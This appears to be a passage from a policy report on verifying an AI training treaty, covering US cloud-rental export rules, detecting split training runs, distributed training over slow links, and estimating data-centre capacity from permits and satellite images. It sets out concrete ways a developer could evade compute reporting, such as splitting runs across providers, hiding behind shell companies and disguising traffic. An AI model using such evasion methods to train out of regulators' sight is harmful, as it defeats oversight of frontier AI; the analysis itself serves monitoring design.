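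Chinese companies can still rent American chips by staying below the rule's threshold or using a provider that has a licence. They can also keep using a data centre that was serving them before the rule, which has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance has a very large recommendation business, so somebody will have to check that the chips it rents for recommending videos aren't being used to train a language model.

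They can probably still use data centres inside the United States too. The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers of chips, although Stan describes the rule as covering data centres anywhere. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if its parent is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives had passed it by May 2026, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate.

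The legal position of older rentals is less settled than it looked. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier deployments were lawful. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule's threshold and how it adds up several sites.

The rule is meant to keep computing capacity from China, so it provides no information about what American tenants are doing. This is a more basic limitation for a treaty, because a Chinese government that suspected an American company of covert training would learn nothing from the rule.

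### A run split among ten providers

Suppose a treaty requires cloud providers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. On the usual assumptions, a run of that size needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. A developer that wants to avoid a report rents a tenth of them from each of ten providers:

29,000 ÷ 10 = 2,900 H100-equivalents each

10²⁶ ÷ 10 = 10²⁵ FLOP each

Each provider sees a customer well below the limit. Each rental is about half the size of INF Tech's in Indonesia and needs about 3 MW in a building that may draw 100 MW. All ten rentals together make up about 0.14% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, or less than 0.06% if the stock reaches 50 million by the end of 2026.

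If the ten groups of chips worked at the same time, they would have to exchange updates over long-distance links, which would create technical problems and leave another trace. The developer could avoid these links by using one provider at a time, saving the partly trained model at each and resuming at the next. But with only 2,900 chips working at any moment, the run would take 1,000 days. To finish in 100 days, the developer would have to rent 29,000 chips from each provider for ten days, and an order that large would be hard to overlook.

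The November rule makes this harder for a Chinese developer. Each share of 2,900 is nearly four times the licence threshold, so the developer would need at least 39 data centres instead of ten to stay below it. The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and balance their work as one system. Clusters from unrelated providers that exchange training updates might count as linked, but BIS hasn't tested this.

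### Identifying customers and reporting large orders

The obvious remedy is to require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks must. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, and ChinaTalk still calls for a similar one. To be useful against covert training, the check would have to identify the customer's ultimate owner. At Nscale, a check of only the named customer would have recorded Spring, a company in Singapore.

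Tan points out that customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies and disguise their IP addresses. The government also has limited capacity to catch them, because BIS is already stretched enforcing its rules on physical chips. Cloud providers would therefore have to do most of the checking, even though they earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. Tan suggests concentrating on companies already under US restrictions and auditing other customers once their use passes a threshold.

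If providers reported large orders, a regulator would have the information without waiting for an audit. The main proposal in Congress, the Cloud Security Act introduced in June, would only let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, IANS, 2026). Providers would have to suspect misuse before they reported it, and in the ten-provider example none of them has much reason to.

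The November rule requires some reporting, mostly about where chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if someone files monthly reports on the shipments. These reports help account for chips, but a list of shipments to a Malaysian data centre doesn't identify its tenants.

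Location checks built into the chips have the same weakness, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is and so passes the check. Chips that could certify facts about a customer's code and data, without revealing them, would be more useful. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the technology for this already exists and would take two to four years to build into AI hardware. Until then, a regulator has to rely on what providers can measure from outside the customer's software.

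### Detecting a run that someone has split up

Seferis and Fist ask whether those measurements would be enough to catch a developer who splits a run to stay below a reporting limit. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid money-laundering checks. They conclude that detection is probably feasible, on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
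- Providers can measure each job's computing, its duration and its network traffic.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The paper's method has two steps. First, each provider sorts its jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. The provider labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training or it exceeds the limits on all three measurements. It labels other jobs "potentially training" if they exceed one or two of the limits. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal one to catch pieces of a larger run. For a legal limit of 10²⁶, the paper suggests 10²⁴.

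In the second step, a program gathers all of one customer's suspicious jobs across providers. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data with each other, and combinations of the two. If the total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run in less than three or four years, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

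In the ten-provider example, each share of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the lower limit, so all ten providers would flag their part. The program would add the shares up to 10²⁶ FLOP and alert the regulator. The speed test alone might be enough, because each share has 2,900 H100-equivalents and about 2,600 could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three years.

Disguising the work wouldn't help much. A developer can add fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot serving users, or imitate a weather simulation, but these disguises only add activity on top of the training operations, which the provider still counts.

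Seferis and Fist did not test their argument on real cloud records, and they report no rates of missed runs or false alarms. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so researchers can't yet measure either rate properly. They accept false alarms to avoid missing a run, and assume that inspecting a few innocent customers is a small burden.

That assumption looks reasonable. By King's upper estimate, about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent. No more than about 3,500 customers could each have been renting over 2,600 of them at once, and the real number must be far smaller because a few customers rent much more. A regulator could send questions to all of them. This would be much easier than checking 10,000 suspicious rooftops, because every customer has a contract with a provider who can be asked about it.

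Missed runs are the bigger worry, because the program adds up jobs by customer and so fails if the developer rents through ten companies that nobody has connected. With 15 such companies, each would need only about 1,900 H100-equivalents, too few to trigger even the four-year version of the speed test. The method therefore depends on providers knowing who owns their customers, and the Nscale filings show how little a company name can reveal. A regulator could also look for regular data exchanges between customers that claim to be unrelated, but the published program doesn't do this.

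The assumption about the number of providers is also doubtful. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but a developer who splits the run needs only providers with a few thousand chips each. Nscale had that many, as did the data centre INF Tech used. Any small provider that stays out of the pool could host part of the run.

Seferis and Fist themselves identify one technical way the program could fail. If the parts of a run could train almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them, there would be no basis for treating simultaneous jobs as one run.

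### Objections to watching the cloud

Cloud customers object that providers would be spying on them. Seferis and Fist reply that providers already collect nearly everything the method needs, and could report it under a customer number instead of a name. This protects a customer's code and data, but it protects identity less well, because each customer must keep the same number across providers and the regulator must be able to look up the name before it can inspect anyone. Foreign customers have another reason for distrust, since US law already lets American intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies.

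Checks cost money and could drive customers away. Tan reports the argument that data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, and adopt Chinese technical standards as well. This danger is limited for now because Chinese chip makers have very few AI chips to spare for export. The burden of checks depends on the threshold. A company renting fewer than 750 H100s faces little burden under the November rule, and a rule for catching 10²⁶ FLOP runs could set an even higher threshold.

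Banning foreign developers from renting cloud capacity could leave a monitor knowing less. When a Chinese developer trains in an American company's cloud, the company has records of how many chips the developer uses and for how long, and the US government has legal ways to get those records. If the developer moves to Huawei chips in China, the US government loses that source of information. Supporters of a ban argue that slowing Chinese AI matters more than monitoring it. A treaty monitor has a different aim, and might prefer to let foreign developers keep renting if cloud providers report the developers' usage.

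Other governments object to American rules that apply on their soil. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule's text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible because China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after an earlier expansion of American controls. Washington says it may set conditions on the use of American technology anywhere, and countries that tolerate evasion could face trade penalties under the new rule.

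That authority doesn't extend to Chinese cloud companies running Chinese chips. Beijing would have to order those companies to take part before their records could be pooled too. Seferis and Fist regard getting the United States, Europe and China to coordinate in this way as the main obstacle to their plan. They suggest that providers could begin by voluntarily sharing records among themselves, but a covert developer would be unlikely to choose a provider that had volunteered.

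## Training split across many small sites

A developer can try to stay below the detection floor by dividing a run among many small data centres, whether it owns them or rents the chips inside. In this approach, called distributed training, chips at different sites train one model and exchange updates over long-distance links. Ordinary internet connections used to be far too slow for this. Newer methods mostly get around the problem, but they waste some computing power.

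### Why developers train in one place

Training adjusts numbers called the model's parameters. In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the training text. At each step, every group works out how it would adjust the parameters. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result to every copy. No group can start the next step until the average is ready. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) points out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that a single slow or broken chip can therefore stall the whole run.

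Each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and a link that carries 100 gigabits per second:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB = 1,600 gigabits

1,600 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 16 seconds

If a step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, each step takes 26 seconds and the run takes 2.6 times as long. A household connection is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years this way.

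A rich company can solve the problem by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would still exchange updates at every step, but the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Nvidia has tested something similar on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

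This kind of splitting makes it easier to find enough electricity but doesn't hide the sites. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design has 300 MW, thirty times the detection floor. A covert developer needs small sites with unremarkable connections.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known way to manage with slow connections is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

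1. Each site takes a copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
2. The site calculates how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends out that change.
3. A coordinating computer averages the changes from all sites and applies the result to the shared model.
4. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

With 500 steps in a round, the sites in the example compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 16 seconds on the exchange, an overhead of about 0.3%.

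On a 100 Mbps connection the same exchange would still take almost four and a half hours, so developers also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounds each to two bits. Each site keeps the changes it leaves out and adds them to later updates. By the paper's figures, this would shrink the 200 GB update to about 2.7 GB. Sending that at 100 Mbps would take under four minutes, or about 4% of the computing time.

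The connection doesn't have to be very reliable either. Reddy's *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) found in simulations that sites could miss 2% of rounds with little harm. The simulations used a toy model with 22,000 parameters, so the exact figure may not hold for large models. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team let each site work at its own pace, so that the others carry on if one drops out.

The main drawback of splitting training is that the model learns less from the same amount of computing. When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of their changes is less useful than an update computed jointly. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the computing of an ordinary run to match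 it. The loss may be smaller for large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) cites experiments in which split training worked better as models grew and sometimes beat standard training.

### What distributed runs have achieved

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest well-documented training run over the internet that produced a finished model. The table compares it with an earlier run and a later test of a bigger model. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads in training.

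| Run | Parameters | Sites | Tokens | FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in all | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, each with at least eight B200s | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 single A100s in five US data centres | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | About 65% of the speed in one place |

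Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far below the current frontier. Covenant-72B's training run used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4's, and half the amount at which the strictest proposed treaty would ban training.

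It was also physically tiny. Twenty sites with eight B200s each add up to about 400 H100-equivalents and 0.4 MW. A satellite analyst could not have noticed any of them.

Orion-100B was a two-day test that did not produce a usable model, but no site held the whole model during training. As Cruz explains in *Orion-100B*, each chip held one slice and passed its results to the next, so a site needed only a single chip. This method requires constant traffic between chips, and the chips in this test were in data centres with fast connections. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, believes this was the largest run of its kind over the open internet, though 0G, another company in the field, lists DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter demonstration from 2025.

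Google has the strongest evidence that the approach works with professional equipment. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In separate tests, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The method can also mix chips of different generations, which would suit a developer limited to whatever chips it can obtain covertly.

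### How far the approach could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen this decade, although it considers the engineering feasible.

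Epoch AI doubts whether volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, would have needed 100 days at its peak speed for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt of AI chips and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, it concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger successor to Covenant-72B on the same network.

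This forecast is only partly relevant to covert training, because a government can buy or seize chips and doesn't need volunteers. It would be limited by how many chips it could obtain without anyone noticing.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to split

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

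Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the chips generating them don't need to exchange data with one another. Each site needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text. Ten thousand words take up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 200 GB for an update to the model. Epoch AI notes that developers often let sites generate attempts with a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working while new parameters arrive.

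INTELLECT-2, a 2025 Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 machines in this way to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that wrote attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If a 10²⁶ FLOP reinforcement learning run had the same proportions, only about 5,800 of its 29,000 H100-equivalents would need fast connections to one another. Those 5,800 would draw 6 MW, which is below the detection floor, and the rest could be scattered among sites that appear to be serving a chatbot. However, Prime Intellect ran its larger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

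### What splitting does to detection

Under Epoch AI's rule for the loss from splitting, a covert developer would need an estimated four sites of just under 10 MW for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10²⁷ FLOP run of the same length would need about 65 such sites, with 650,000 H100-equivalents in total, more than twice as many as at a single site. If every site were kept to 1 MW, the developer would need about 65 sites for the 10²⁶ run and 1,100 for the 10²⁷ run.

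More sites mean more leases, deliveries and technicians, any of which could expose the project. Suppose that a monitor has a 5% chance of finding each site. The chance of finding at least one is 19% with four sites but 96% with 65:

1 − 0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.96

That calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats the sites as independent. A developer would probably use one design throughout, so analysts who miss it at one site may miss it at all of them. Finding one small data centre also proves little, because thousands of legitimate ones exist, but it can lead analysts to the supplier, the staff and the other sites.

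### Catching a split run during a pause

The most detailed study of the problem is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and Rahman examines what a well-funded developer could achieve by keeping every site below that size. Rahman's simulator assumes ordinary 100 Mbps connections and a monitor who is actively searching.

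It also allows the developer about two years, since a treaty that slowed everyone's progress would make such a long run worthwhile.

| Size of run, after losses from splitting (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
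| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is lower because a small site has little memory and can hold only a small model. Past a certain point, training a small model on more text uses computing power inefficiently. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too large for moderate cases, since developers often train small models for longer to make them cheap to run.

The most expensive project in the table would spend $3.8 billion on the equivalent of a 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run. That matches GPT-4's estimated training compute but is about a sixtieth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, so the table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that split runs could match current frontier models. The results are much more worrying for low compute limits, because breaking the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take two sites and cost less than many houses.

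All these figures are extrapolations. The experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency estimates used models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and Rahman applies the results to up to 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good text, which may not be true at 10²⁶ FLOP. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its updates almost ten times as much as Rahman had first assumed, with negligible loss.

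Rahman then rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real hidden network.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
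| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

Limits on internet speed would make it harder to split training across small sites. At 10 Mbps, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need 3,082 sites instead of 34 and cost $2.8 billion. But a government would have to slow down everyone's internet to impose the limits, and a developer with half a million dollars of chips in a building can easily pay for a faster line. Rahman advises against them.

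**Monitoring internet traffic** fails because the traffic is encrypted and there isn't much of it. Each site needs less than 40 Mbps, below the average upload speed of an American home. The developer can add pauses and irrelevant data to disguise the pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection.

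**A chip registry** works well because splitting a run wastes computing, so the developer needs more chips. But today's counts miss roughly a million H100-equivalents, far more than the 75,000 or so H100s needed for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. A 10²⁵ FLOP run takes only 544 chips, so the registry would have to be almost complete to catch it. Developers could also mix in old chips that have no location checks.

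**Whistleblowers** become more likely as the number of sites grows. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and argues that somebody would talk. This is convincing for a very large project, but by Rahman's later figures a 10²⁵ run would use 34 sites, which a small, trusted crew could maintain. Rahman gives whistleblower programmes a low rating against states because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another government's project.

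The draft treaty originally defined clusters only by computing speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are no faster than 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model. To close this loophole, MIRI has added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI said in its April summary that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating. In a May paper, Rahman estimated that it raises the cost by about 50% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and requires five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Developers could partly evade the limit by splitting a model across sites, as in Orion-100B, and Rahman's estimate includes the resulting losses.

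**Challenge inspections** at one site could lead inspectors to more, because a site may contain evidence of the others. Inspectors would have to visit the suspected sites at the same time, since the newest methods let training continue when some sites drop out. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, visiting 34 sites would take almost two years.

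Ordinary police and intelligence work would support all of these. A private company would struggle to hide $441 million of chip purchases from financial investigators, but $1.6 million of purchases would attract little attention. A state can hide much larger sums in a military budget.

### Whether splitting ends site detection

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training methods keep scaling. It cites Mueller, who regards AI computing as just distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

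Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* counters that splitting must be costly, because AI companies keep building giant data centres even though power for them is hard to find. This is decent evidence about commercial training, but weaker evidence about a cheat, who might gladly pay three times as much (Rahman's estimate for a 10²⁵ run at 100 Mbps) to avoid being caught. Epoch AI also attributes the preference for single sites partly to permits and engineering complexity, which a determined government could overcome.

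Which side is right depends mostly on the compute threshold. At 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, splitting barely affects satellite monitoring, because a single site for such a run is already too small to find. At 10²⁶, splitting seriously weakens monitoring, because one 29 MW site would probably be visible while four smaller ones might not be. At 10²⁷, the developer would need 65 sites and about two-thirds of a million chips, as many as smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025. Hiding that many purchases and people would be harder than hiding any one building.

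A monitor could respond by requiring smaller sites to register. *The Closing Window* notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and the draft treaty's registration threshold is already very low.

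## Growth in America, the Gulf and China

Epoch AI's database now covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW. The database covered only 13 sites, all American, when it launched in November 2025, so much of the increase comes from a wider search. But companies are also building quickly. How much an outsider can learn about a new site depends greatly on where it is.

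The table compares the three regions. Its first row covers data centres of every kind, using estimates for the end of 2026 from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The other rows use Epoch AI's figures for individual AI sites, including those in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| | United States | Gulf | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 56 GW | Part of about 14 GW for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Over 24 GW |
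| A leading AI site now | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW of IT power, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | Stargate UAE: nothing running in late November | VNET Bayin Ulanqab: 221 MW, 123,000 H100-equivalents |
| A leading AI site as projected | Meta Hyperion: 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 | Stargate UAE: 1,000 MW, 2.0 million in January 2028 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab: 700 MW, 388,000 in September 2027 |

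China's total leaves out another 20 GW with planned opening dates and 30 GW that companies have merely announced.

Chinese sites get much less computing from each megawatt, because they mostly use Huawei's chips. The VNET site needs about 1.8 kW for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 kW at Colossus 2 and a projected 0.5 kW at Stargate UAE. A 10²⁶ FLOP run, which takes 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, would therefore need 52 MW at the VNET site, 24 MW at Colossus 2 and 14 MW at Stargate UAE. As a side effect, American export controls make covert training in China easier to see, unless the developer has smuggled Nvidia chips.

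### Larger sites, and more of them

Epoch AI estimates that since mid-2024 the IT power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold growth a year) and its computing capacity every seven months (about 3.3-fold). Colossus 2 now has 125 times the power of a site at the 10 MW detection floor, and outsiders would notice the construction of its successor.

Known construction plans imply somewhat slower growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would lead the world in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the seven-month doubling continued, the leader would have over 5 million by then. Such projections can be too low, though. The June set had no site passing 1.1 million before October 2027, but Colossus 2 already has.

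Growth also makes an ordinary large site stand out less. In Epoch AI's June data, only one site had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. There were 11 a year later and 24 by 11 June 2026, excluding a Chinese site whose estimate Epoch AI has since cut. Koopmanschap and Barten put 100,000 H100-equivalents at the top of the range they think someone could hide, and a site that size would now be smaller than Google's site in Omaha.

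The effect on a monitor depends on the size of the model the cheat wants to train. A run as large as Nesov estimates for the biggest models of 2026 would need 380,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days, and only five of the 24 sites had that many. A new site of that size would still attract attention. All 24 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the same time, so a covert site built for a run of that size would be hard to pick out from the many others.

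The cheat might not need a separate site. Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart and have the same chip owner or operator. An extra 100 MW building on a large campus could hold around 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Satellites would photograph the building, but analysts would probably record it as an expansion of the campus.

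### What outsiders can learn in America

Of the 56 sites in Epoch AI's June data, 51 were in the United States. The current database has 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

American sites generate a lot of paperwork besides the air-quality permits that analysts rely on most. Epoch AI found useful details of Google's Goodnight site in a tax agreement, and learned the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene from a report by the developer, Crusoe. Many local governments put permits online, and AI tools now do much of the searching. But practices vary, and the permits for some data centres are not online.

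People who oppose data centres are another source of information, because they have reason to read the filings and contact reporters. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where a Stargate site is under construction, has banned future data centres, and that residents have opposed the Michigan site.

Permits describe plans, which can change after construction starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI's June data list Microsoft as the owner and user there. A monitor could not have told from the construction which company would use the buildings.

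Secret tenancy is a more lasting problem than the shell companies on permits. Epoch AI says that AI companies' rental arrangements for particular data centres are often secret. In June it projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by the data-centre company QTS, would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, more than any other site in the world at that date. Epoch's data listed neither the owner nor the user of the chips at this site and five others.

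So even in the most open of the three regions, outsiders could forecast the power of a future world-leading data centre without knowing who would train models there. This is a small problem for a domestic regulator, which could ask QTS. A foreign monitor would need a treaty right to ask, or a source inside one of the companies.

### Capacity announced and built in the Gulf

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the first site in OpenAI's Stargate programme outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 will probably own its chips. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to June 2025 and found two partly built 100 MW buildings in an image from November 2025. As of 23 November 2026, it counted no operating computing capacity at the site, but expected the first 200 MW around 1 December and the full 1 GW in January 2028.

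Those dates are educated guesses. Epoch AI reasoned that the two buildings looked three to six months behind the Khazna data centre at Ajman but were progressing faster. Ajman was already more than a year late. The 1 GW date assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings will follow at staggered intervals, but the November 2025 image showed no clear sign of any of them.

Saudi plans are further from completion. In 2025 the developer DataVolt and the Neom project signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW campus. According to Epoch AI's older list of AI supercomputers, the first 300 MW should open in 2028 and the whole campus in 2031. The announced Saudi and Emirati projects total 2.5 GW, none of which was running by late November 2026. A monitor who relied on announcements would greatly overestimate what the Gulf can train today.

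American chip licences may limit this growth more than construction does. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these are Blackwell chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, a year's allowance would provide 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW.

Completing the site would take another 1.77 million H100-equivalents:

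1,770,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 700,000 Blackwell chips, or seven years' allowance

To finish by January 2028, the project would need much faster chips, a larger allowance or both. The US government can also use the licences to count the chips before they leave the supplier, which gives it unusually good information about another country's computing. A Chinese monitor would learn little from the licences unless Washington shared the records, and they don't show who uses the chips after delivery.

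Gulf sites are also harder to measure from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, owners in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may put substations indoors to control the temperature. The cables leading out may still be visible, but analysts couldn't compare the equipment with a known substation the way they did at Colossus. Epoch AI lists the type of cooling at Stargate UAE as unknown, so it has had to base its estimate on company statements, construction progress and the chips likely to be available.

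### Satellite images during the 2026 Iran war

The only high-resolution image listed for Stargate UAE is more than a year old. Epoch AI doesn't say why there is no newer one, but American companies held back images of the region for part of that year because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran around the end of February 2026.

The restrictions tightened in stages. Planet Labs, which operates about 200 imaging satellites, first delayed the release of some Middle East images by 14 days (*War is getting harder to hide from space*, Scientific American). Its competitor Vantor also limited access. Both companies said that no government had ordered this (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, The Spokesman-Review). On 4 April, Planet emailed customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely,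 at the US government's request (Shakil, Reuters, 2026). The email, obtained by the Columbia Journalism Review, said that Washington had asked all imagery providers to do the same "voluntarily". Planet applied the change retroactively to images taken since 8 March.

By early July Planet was restoring its Middle East service, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in the autumn the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to a New York Times report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that companies were limiting images of the region. American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using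 the images to target US forces.

The US government obtained an indefinite blackout of commercial satellite images by requesting one. The blackout was not about data centres, but the government could make the same request about a site it wanted to protect from scrutiny, including one that trains models for an American company. That is a risk for anyone who depends on these images to watch data centres.

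The blackout was far from complete. The Washington Post found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). Its reporters located 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Sentinel-2 would also have shown new halls under construction at Stargate UAE, but not the cooling fans that analysts use to estimate a site's power.

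A gap in the images also hinders a search for data centres less than it hinders reporting on a war, because a hall takes well over a year to build and is still there when images return. The gap from March to July would mainly have given a monitor less warning, and might also have hidden the date when a building started operating. A longer restriction would be more serious, because a training run can finish in 100 days.

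Data Center Map, the public directory that published *Stargate UAE*, has also become more cautious. It now shows addresses and coordinates in some Middle Eastern countries only to paying customers. A state with its own high-resolution satellites could ignore all these restrictions, but researchers, journalists and most governments could not.

### How researchers measured Huawei's Horinger site

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese AI data centre. It concludes that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

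The researchers found Huawei's Horinger data centre by searching broadly across China's main data-centre regions and then examining the strongest candidates. The site was already public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that villages were demolished to make room.

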